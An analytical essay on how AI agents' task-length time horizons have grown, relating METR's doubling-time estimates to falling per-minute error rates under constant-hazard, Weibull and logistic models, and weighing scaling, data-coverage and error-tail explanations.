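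This is the best support for the scaling account so far, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their evidence decisive, since it rests on only two model families. They also calculated how fast algorithms would have to improve to reconcile their slope with METR's trend. The result, about 3.5 times a year, seems to fit well with the independent estimate of 3, but putting it back into the formula necessarily recovers METR's trend. The check above avoids this circularity by using the independent estimate, though with Ho's best guess of 10 times a year instead of 3, the predicted doubling time falls to 4.7 months. And because the slope comes from horizons, it can't show whether agents fail one step at a time.

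Recovery from mistakes may help explain why horizons respond to compute so much more strongly than loss does. The rate of fatal errors is the rate of mistakes multiplied by the fraction left unrepaired. If both fell with compute at the corrected loss exponent of 0.178, their product would fall with an exponent of 0.356, which would close about two thirds of the gap. This is only an illustration, since neither quantity has to follow the loss, but it shows that slow improvements in two abilities can combine to reduce fatal errors fairly fast.

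### Coverage: learning more of the possible subtasks

In the coverage account, the error rate is the share of a field's subtasks that an agent has not learned to do, and training lowers it by supplying relevant examples and practice. An agent may well get stuck on a subtask if it has seen only one or two vaguely similar ones, but it will rarely go far wrong after seeing many similar ones. If relevant data grows exponentially over time, and the share of unlearned subtasks falls as a power of the data, the error rate falls exponentially with time.

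Data here corresponds to cumulative production in Wright's law, and the trend over time corresponds to Moore's law. A power law between data and error covers cases that a trend over time cannot, such as a year when developers collect unusually little data or a field where they have hardly any, though it is not a deep explanation.

Michaud and colleagues offer a mechanism that would produce such a power law. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, and that models learn the most frequently useful pieces first. They also suppose that the share of predictions that rely on the k-th most useful piece is proportional to 1/k^(1+z), for some positive z. If a model has learned the first n pieces, the share of predictions that still need a missing piece is proportional to 1/n^z.

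The amount of data determines n. Suppose a model needs to see a piece used some minimum number of times to learn it. With D examples, it learns every piece common enough to appear that often, so n grows as D^(1/(1+z)). Substituting this into the previous result gives an error that falls as D^(−z/(1+z)).

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small neural network had to work out whether the number of ones among three specific bits out of 100 was odd or even. Some subtasks appeared more often than others, with z set to 0.4. The network learned each one quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly along the predicted power law. In real language, by contrast, the loss on most tokens improved at several different model sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on many pieces of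 knowledge. The evidence that these pieces follow a power law was tentative.

The exponent z/(1+z) is always less than 1, so halving the error takes more than twice the data. In the artificial problem it takes about 11 times as much. This allows a rough test of the coverage account. Efficient training increases data and parameters in equal proportion, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues supports this rule. If compute grows 5 times a year, training text therefore grows about 2.2 times a year. Even if the error fell in full inverse proportion to the amount of text, which the mechanism doesn't quite allow, horizons would double only every 10 months. For horizons to double every seven months, relevant data would have to grow by at least 3.3 times a year. Growth in the amount of text is too slow for that, so the account works only if the data has also become more relevant to the tasks.

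Training data has probably improved. According to Ho's review, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the likelier explanation. For example, according to Epoch AI's research collection *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model. More training compute therefore can't explain GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5.

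In a cleaner test by Krajewski and colleagues, more compute reduced errors only where the training data contained something relevant. Their main training mix was 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. When they trained similar models on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, accuracy still followed a power law on eight general benchmarks, but the models performed no better than chance on code and mathematics.

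The main weakness of the coverage account is that nobody can independently measure how relevant training data is. If horizons grow faster than the amount of data, a defender can always reply that the data must have become more relevant, which is hard to test. The account also doesn't easily explain why some agents do better when they reason for longer before acting, since extra reasoning adds no training data. Longer reasoning might help an agent use half-learned skills, but that would be a different mechanism with its own limits.

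### A long tail of errors

According to the error-tail account, between releases developers look at how the current model fails and fix the most common problems first. Rare problems can wait, and some go unnoticed. If an agent usually gets stuck within ten minutes, its developers will seldom see a failure that would occur once in a hundred hours of work.

Suppose that errors come in many types, and that each type is rarer than the one before it by a constant factor ρ, which is less than 1. If the most common type has frequency f, the frequencies are f, fρ, fρ² and so on. Once developers have fixed the first s types, the total frequency of the remaining errors is

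fρ^s + fρ^(s+1) + fρ^(s+2) + … = fρ^s / (1 − ρ)

If each release fixes n more types, s rises by n and the total error rate is multiplied by the same factor, ρ^n, every time. For example, if each type is 6.7% rarer than the one before and each release fixes ten types, every release halves the error rate. The horizon therefore doubles with each release, although the developers do the same amount of work each time.

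The result depends heavily on the shape of the tail. The table compares this geometric tail with a power-law tail in which the frequency of the k-th type is proportional to 1/k². Developers fix ten types in each release, and the comparison starts after they have already fixed ten.

| Releases since the start | Remaining error, geometric tail | Horizon | Remaining error, power-law tail | Horizon |
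|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | about 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | about 1/3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | about 1/4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | about 1/5 | 5 |

The power-law tail contains so many rare error types that fixing the same number in each release lowers the error rate by less and less. The horizon then grows linearly. To keep it doubling, developers would have to double the total number of types fixed with every release, for example from 10 after the first to 20 after the second and 40 after the third.

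Horizons can therefore grow exponentially with either tail, depending on how fast repairs are made. A geometric tail requires a constant number of repairs per release, and a power-law tail requires an exponentially growing number. A power-law tail with exponentially growing repairs is close to the coverage account, with repairs in place of learned subtasks. This combination also seems more plausible, because research effort has grown. Whitfill and colleagues cite growth in OpenAI's staff of 1.6 times a year, on top of rapidly growing compute for experiments. If the tail were geometric and repairs had increased with this effort, horizons would have grown faster than exponentially. The quanta results for language also point to a power-law tail, to the extent that they apply to agents' mistakes.

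No one has published a count of agents' failure types that could settle whether this account is correct. Researchers would need to measure how often each type occurs in successive models and check that fixing one type doesn't create others. Even without that evidence, the account offers two possible explanations if growth speeds up. Repairs may be coming faster, for instance because developers can train a model automatically on any failure that a program can detect. Or each repair may be generalizing further, removing several rare types along with the common one.

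### What slower growth in compute would do

The accounts differ most in their predictions for a slowdown in compute growth. In the scaling account, horizon growth follows growth in effective compute, and Whitfill and colleagues argue that efficiency gains would slow as well. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. When compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a proportional rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon and doubles its doubling time. If human researchers are included as a separate input, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The model assumes that AI systems can't make up for missing compute by doing the research themselves.

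Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, which stays near the historical trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under this forecast, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 at a 50% success rate, and seven years later than the simple trend suggests at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because agents reach that reliability later, so more of the remaining growth takes place after the slowdown. The forecasts are also sensitive to the slight flattening in the data. When they let returns to compute diminish as the fit suggested, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

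Spending shows little sign of slowing so far. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. But Epoch AI's trends dashboard shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year, compared with 5x for frontier training compute. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a while by using a larger share of them or by running for longer. Epoch AI's *longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in scale since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

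If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 12 months under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the slower compute growth, the doubling time would be about 9 months. The scale-dependent gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* make 12 months more plausible, because some of the measured software progress would disappear without larger training runs.

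Under the coverage account, a shortage of new, relevant data could slow the growth of horizons even while compute kept growing. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quanta derivation to this case. Repeated passes over the same text do not add new rare skills, so the number of skills a model learns depends on both its size and the amount of distinct data. In programming and mathematics, developers can generate new practice data automatically because a program can check the results. This takes compute, so a compute slowdown would eventually slow the supply of new data in these fields too.

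In the error-tail account, the growth of time horizons depends on how many failure types developers fix per year. Less compute would slow that growth only insofar as it slowed the fixes, for example by limiting experiments. Longer gaps between releases would also slow growth unless each release fixed correspondingly more failure types.

### Whether progress carries over to other fields

The scaling account implies the most transfer between fields. A larger training run should reduce errors in every field in the training mix, though at different speeds. Krajewski and colleagues' exponents differ by a factor of three between benchmarks, and under the chain argument the growth rates of the corresponding horizons would differ by the same factor.

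If coverage drives progress, gains should be largely confined to tasks that resemble the training data. Huge amounts of automated practice in software would then do little for robotics, negotiation or laboratory work, and horizons in those fields would grow little until someone collected relevant experience. On the error-tail account, gains would transfer partially, because some failures are common to many fields and others are not. For example, repeating an action that has already failed, which was frequent for GPT-4 but rare for o1, is harmful in any long task, while misusing a particular programming library is harmful only in tasks that require it.

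In September 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on its capabilities index and a record score of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. This is a small piece of evidence that data or methods matter as well as effective compute, because a single quantity of effective compute would rank the two models the same way in both fields. The gap in software engineering is modest, though. The overall index has been rising by 14 points a year, and if the software score rises at a similar pace, three points amount to two to three months of progress.

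## How fast have measured horizons grown, and what fall in error does that imply?

METR has published three main estimates of how fast time horizons grow, and the estimated doubling time has shortened as newer models entered the data. Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 131 days for models released from 2023 onwards. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added new and longer tasks and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

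### From doubling times to error rates

Under the constant-hazard model, if the horizon doubles every D months, the hazard rate falls each year to 2^(−12/D) of its previous value. A doubling time of seven months leaves 30% of the hazard rate after one year and 9% after two, while a doubling time of 3.6 months leaves 10% and 1%. The ratio between the two cases thus grows from about three to about nine. The table converts METR's estimates in the same way.

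| Models and tasks | Doubling time (95% interval) | Hazard rate left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days (166–240) | 29% (22–35%) |
| The same, at 80% success | 204 days | 29% |
| 2023 to 2025, original tasks | 165 days (129–211) | 22% (14–30%) |
| 2023 to 2025, Time Horizon 1.1 tasks | 131 days (107–161) | 14% (9–21%) |
| 2024 to 2025, Time Horizon 1.1 tasks | 89 days | 6% |
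| November 2026 update | 110 days (64–149) | 10% (2–18%) |

Under the same model, a one-hour horizon implies the hazard rate of 1.16% per minute given earlier, and a forty-hour horizon implies 0.693/2,400, or 0.029% per minute. On average, an agent with a one-hour horizon makes a fatal error every 87 minutes of task length, and an agent with a forty-hour horizon makes one every 58 hours.

The best models now have a time horizon of roughly forty hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. GPT-2, the earliest model in the series, had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, which corresponds to a fatal error about every three seconds.

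| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Hazard rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | 1.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes (74–201) | 0.57% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117–480) | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes (170–729) | 0.22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–66) | 0.10% |
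| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 40 hours | 0.03% |

Hazard rates calculated from horizons have fallen nearly 700-fold since GPT-4. The chain argument has to account for an improvement in reliability of that size, but these rates are not evidence for the argument.

The rows also come from different versions of METR's test. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026. In March, METR removed a term from its curve-fitting that had made every curve slightly too shallow, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 includes this correction.

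### A faster second phase

Even without fitting a trend, we can see that growth has sped up. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled 6.7 times in 49 months, or once every 7.3 months. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled 6.5 times in 32 months, or once every 4.9 months.

If error fell at one steady rate, horizons would follow a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, but the measured line bends upwards. Under the derivation, this means the hazard rate used to halve 1.7 times a year and now halves 3.3 times a year. Either each generation of models cuts the error by more than before, or generations arrive more often. The algebra works equally well for both periods, so the reason the rate changed must lie outside it.

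Releases have become frequent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that interval, each release would have to cut the hazard rate by 22% for the horizon to double every seven months, and by 38% for it to double every 3.6 months.

Some of the bend may come from the measurements. When METR changed its tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It couldn't re-run the models from before 2023, so its trend for the whole period since 2019 combines old estimates with new ones. That trend still has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as with the original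 tasks, but a straight line fits it slightly less well.

The plateau that Nguyen and Fithian found, where tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, could also exaggerate the speed-up. The best models crossed that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when a small gain in ability could produce a large gain in horizon. But the plateau can't explain the growth above that range, from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than five with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

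A forecast is a better test because nobody could adjust it to fit the result. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent acceleration was real. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. The measured horizon of about a work week is at the upper end of that range and at least twice what the old trend implied. If the horizon had doubled every 131 days from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, it would have reached about 35 hours by November 2026, which is close to what METR found.

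By March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The November measurement is well short of that, although it does not cover every model released since.

It is much less clear whether growth has sped up again since 2024. METR's November interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, excludes the original seven months but includes both the 131 days (4.3 months) measured from 2023 onwards and the 89 days (2.9 months) measured from 2024 onwards. The data are consistent with either one change of pace followed by steady growth or a gradual acceleration.

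The difference in pace changes forecasts substantially. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a one-month horizon (167 working hours) and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A naive extrapolation of the November trend reaches 200-hour tasks in July 2027. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, which is a little over eight months at the central estimate, five or eleven months at the ends of the interval, and sixteen months at the original pace. Under the constant-hazard model, a 200-hour horizon means a hazard rate of 0.006% per minute, or on average one fatal error in about 290 hours of task length.

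### Explanations for the change of pace

The most common explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Developers began using it on a large scale in 2024 to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate thoughts before they answer or act. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, argues that this added about two years of progress at almost no extra cost. Reinforcement learning then used only a small part of training compute, so developers could scale it up very quickly without spending more overall. According to the post, two years of doublings every 3.5 months left horizons about ten times longer than doublings every seven months would have over the same period.

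If so, the fast phase should be temporary. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of training compute, the compute used for it can grow only as fast as total compute. The post's best guess was that growth would slow during 2026 and 2027 and return to the seven-month pace. METR's estimate of 3.6 months in November 2026 does not yet show a slowdown, though one could have begun without being detectable in a single year of data with such a wide interval.

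Epoch AI tested several measures of capability for acceleration, and the results fit this explanation. Progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward the model automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so acceleration would be hard to detect.

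More reinforcement learning has not produced sudden jumps in time horizons. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought it might bring an eight-hour horizon by that month. GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours on the tasks METR used at the time. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and described progress in 2025 as perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. METR later revised its tasks, and the acceleration now looks larger and earlier, so its apparent timing depends heavily on the tasks used.

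Agents may also succeed more often because they use more compute while working on a task. Ord has argued that this has driven much of the recent progress. The extra compute would lower the measured error rate without a better-trained model, and growth would slow once adding more became too expensive.

The scaling account can also explain a faster phase, but at the slope Whitfill and colleagues fitted, effective compute would have to grow much faster. Each doubling of the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute, so a seven-month doubling time requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time requires about 160-fold. If raw training compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency gains would have to rise from about 3-fold to about 32-fold a year. That is within the 2- to 50-fold range that Anson Ho considers plausible, but well above his best guess of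 10-fold. The slope could also have become steeper since Whitfill and colleagues estimated it, because the models they used predate large-scale reinforcement learning for agents.

AI systems may also be speeding up the research that improves them. METR examined this with access to Anthropic's internal evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research.

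This can't explain the change of pace around 2024, because the comparison period is part of the fast phase. It also concerns Epoch AI's capabilities index, not time horizons. If horizons had sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) would have fallen to about 2.2 months, which is barely inside METR's November interval. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to assess. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

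### How firm the numbers are

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the doubling time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under the constant-hazard model, its hazard rate could therefore be from 0.018% to 0.22% per minute, a twelvefold range. The interval is wide mainly because the test set has too few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the estimate of where its success rate falls to 50% depends on very few results.

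A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left those out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the change was 5 to 10%. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at making existing programs faster or better, which is mostly what RE-Bench tests.

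Uncertain task lengths also tend to inflate the longest horizons. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated the rest. The highest figures in any noisy set are likely to be overestimates, so some of the tasks listed as very long are probably shorter. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. Capping every task at eight hours, a cruder correction, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

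These corrections matter less for the growth rate than for individual horizons. If a recent model's true horizon is 40% lower than the measured one, the true trend is about three quarters of a doubling behind, which is less than three months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. An error that affects every model equally doesn't change the doubling time, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the slope than in any single horizon because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers the estimates for all models together.

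ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this for the human timings, since doubling times changed by less than 10%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. With a doubling time of 131 days, the hazard rate after a year would be 14% of its starting value. Changing that doubling time by 10% in either direction would give 12% to 17%, a narrower range than the one METR already reports.

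Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend line. Overestimating the lengths of long tasks would make growth look too fast, since only recent models can do those tasks. The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test would probably have the opposite effect. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so the recorded lengths of the hardest tasks would be too short and growth would be faster than METR's figures suggest.

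The November estimate of a forty-hour horizon depends especially on the new tasks, because METR had warned that its older set was unreliable above 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the existing relationship between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI may not hold for longer tasks. If difficulty rises unusually slowly between 16 and 100 hours, horizons will grow quickly through that range, as they did between 2 and 30 minutes.

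### Other sets of tasks

Horizons on other tasks also grow exponentially, but at different speeds. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software projects. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The researchers suspect that part of the gap comes from how the benchmark's creators estimated task lengths. Those estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code, and may understate how long an outside contractor would need, especially for the easier problems. That would make the range of task lengths look wider than it is, and progress look faster.

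On WeirdML, horizons have doubled about every 4.8 months, which implies that the hazard rate falls to 18% of its starting value in a year. This pace is between METR's long-run and recent rates, so the lack of a detectable speed-up on WeirdML doesn't imply slow progress.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison beyond software tasks to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though many of the benchmarks had less detailed or less reliable data than METR's own. METR reports similar exponential trends with different absolute horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Time horizons are not very meaningful for video understanding, because how long a task took a person had little to do with whether AI systems succeeded.

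Agents have shorter horizons on messy tasks, but those horizons don't clearly grow more slowly. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on others of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. In the chain argument, this means that messiness raises the hazard rate per minute without noticeably changing how long that rate takes to halve.

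Recent data from AI companies give more reason for doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with the success of agents on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. The exact ratios are uncertain because the METR-style figures are estimated from scores on Epoch AI's index, not measured directly.

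The OpenAI report that Naam draws on, *Research acceleration* (2026), allows a rough estimate of the growth rate on real work. In March, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 46%. Under the constant-hazard model, the hazard rate is proportional to the negative logarithm of the success rate. That logarithm fell from 1.47 to 0.78, which implies a halving time of about 7.6 months, twice as long as METR's latest estimate and close to its original one. Researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. If they didn't, error rates on this work are falling to about a third of their value each year, compared with about a tenth under METR's latest estimate.

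## Does success fall with task length as a constant error rate requires?

On METR's tasks, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant error rate requires. Agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the constant-hazard model predicts from their 50% horizons. Horizons can still grow exponentially, but the relation between falling error and growing horizons changes.

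### Ord's fit

Ord's evidence for a constant hazard was a chart by Kwa and colleagues at METR that shows how often each of six agents succeeded on tasks of different lengths. METR had fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results, and Ord added an exponential decay curve. The exponential curve fitted better for some agents and worse for others. Ord judged it about as good overall, without a statistical comparison, and preferred it because it was simpler, with one adjustable number (the half-life) instead of two.

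Ord called the result suggestive and asked for a formal test. He also warned that other sets of tasks might behave differently, and noticed that METR's human data didn't fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A constant hazard rate predicts 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord mistakenly gave the prediction as 6.25%, so people depart from a constant hazard rate far more than his essay suggests.

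One explanation he offered is that people are better at repairing their earlier mistakes. Another is that the human curve averages over people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks, and the average would fall more slowly than an exponential.

Differences in difficulty per minute between tasks can have the same effect on an agent's curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 3 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 50 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 12.5 minutes. Their ratio is 4, even though the hazard is constant within every task.

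### Comparing the 80% and 50% horizons

Under the constant-hazard model, every agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon, which makes it about three times shorter. In METR's 2025 paper it was four to six times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons, 59 and 15 minutes, differ by a factor of 3.9, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Noise could explain that one ratio, but not why the ratios generally lie between four and six.

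METR reads both horizons off the same logistic curve, so their ratio is 4^(1/β) and depends only on the slope. METR's comparison of domains gives the average slope in the original data as roughly 0.6, so the log odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. In the form of the curve used here, that slope corresponds to a β of about 0.87 and a ratio of 5. For the ratio to be 3.1, β would have to be about 1.22.

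Part of the gap may come from the measurements. Errors in the recorded task lengths flatten the curve, because some tasks listed as long are really short and vice versa. METR's fitting method also made every curve slightly too shallow until the March 2026 correction.

When METR removed failures on trivial tasks from Claude Opus 4.6's record, the ratio between the two horizons fell by more than half. These failures are real, but they suggest a different kind of departure from a constant error rate. An agent might have a small chance of failing any task, however short, in addition to a risk that grows with the task's length.

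### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's revision

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton carried out the kind of analysis that Ord had asked for. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest curve in survival analysis. It can be written as

p = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

where p is the probability of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and κ is the shape. If κ is 1, this is the constant-hazard model, and the exponent t/h is the number of half-lives in the task. If κ is below 1, the exponent grows more slowly than the task does. At a κ of 0.7, for example, doubling the length multiplies the exponent by 1.62 instead of 2.

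Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The human value fits the data that had puzzled Ord. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it predicts 22% success at 12 hours.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the correction because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He noted that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would not have persuaded him. He reads the values of κ as clustering around 0.6 and changing little as models improved, while the overall level of the hazard has fallen.

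The shape sets the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/κ) of the 50% horizon, and other success rates work the same way.

| Shape, κ | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 4.1 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 420 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 1,200 |
| 0.37 (people) | 21 | 93,000 |

METR's ratios of four to six correspond to a κ between about 0.82 and 0.63, which is within Hamilton's range. Both results come from METR's data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

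The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven of the models, and that the logistic had a slight edge overall. The next table, which gives the chance of success for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, shows why it is hard to tell from the data which curve is better.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Logistic, β = 0.87 |
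|---|---|---|---|
| 3¾ minutes | 96% | 91% | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 0.8% | 8% |

Below the 50% horizon, where agents have plenty of tasks to attempt, the last two columns are nearly the same. They differ more at lengths many times the horizon and at very high success rates. The table's Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon of about 9 seconds, and its logistic curve gives about 18. The gap is larger in Hamilton's own fits, where Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism, but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

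METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

If κ is below 1, people who need reliable agents will wait longer for them. With a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon reaches any given length 43 months after the 50% horizon does under the constant-hazard model. The wait is about 61 months with a κ of 0.7 and about 54 months on the logistic curve.

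### The growth rule without a constant hazard

The derivation needs only a small change to allow for other shapes. The useful quantity is the *cumulative hazard*, −ln p, which is the total hazard over a whole task. On the Weibull curve it is

−ln p = 0.693 × (t/h)^κ

Now keep the task length t fixed and suppose that a new model divides the cumulative hazard by a factor f. The term (t/h)^κ must then fall by the same factor. Since t hasn't changed, h^κ has risen by f, and the horizon has grown by

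f^(1/κ)

If κ is 1, the horizon grows by a factor of f, as before. If κ is 0.7, halving the cumulative hazard makes the horizon 2.7 times as long. For logistic curves, the same rule applies to the odds of failure, (t/h)^β, instead of the cumulative hazard, so dividing the odds by f multiplies the horizon by f^(1/β).

Exponential growth therefore continues if the shape stays the same from one generation to the next and the cumulative hazard at a fixed length keeps falling by a constant factor. But the doubling time is now κ times the halving time of the cumulative hazard. With a κ of 0.7, a seven-month doubling time requires the cumulative hazard to halve only every ten months. When κ was 1, the rise in horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra implied a nearly 700-fold fall in the hazard rate. With a κ of 0.7, the same rise implies about a 100-fold fall in the cumulative hazard on tasks of any fixed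 length.

This differs from Ord's remark, in the web version of his 2025 essay, that dividing the hazard by some factor at every point of a task lengthens all horizons by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. That holds only when the hazard is constant. If the hazard declines with length, the length a better agent gains has a lower hazard than the length it could already manage, so the horizon grows by more than the factor.

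The rule also makes it a little easier to explain growth by scaling. Krajewski and colleagues found that −ln Q, where Q is benchmark accuracy, falls as a power of compute. At a fixed task length, −ln Q is a cumulative hazard. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, their exponent for the HumanEval programming problems gives a time-horizon doubling time of about 18 months at a κ of 1. If success on such problems falls with length at a κ of 0.7, the doubling time is about 13 months, which is still much longer than in METR's trend.

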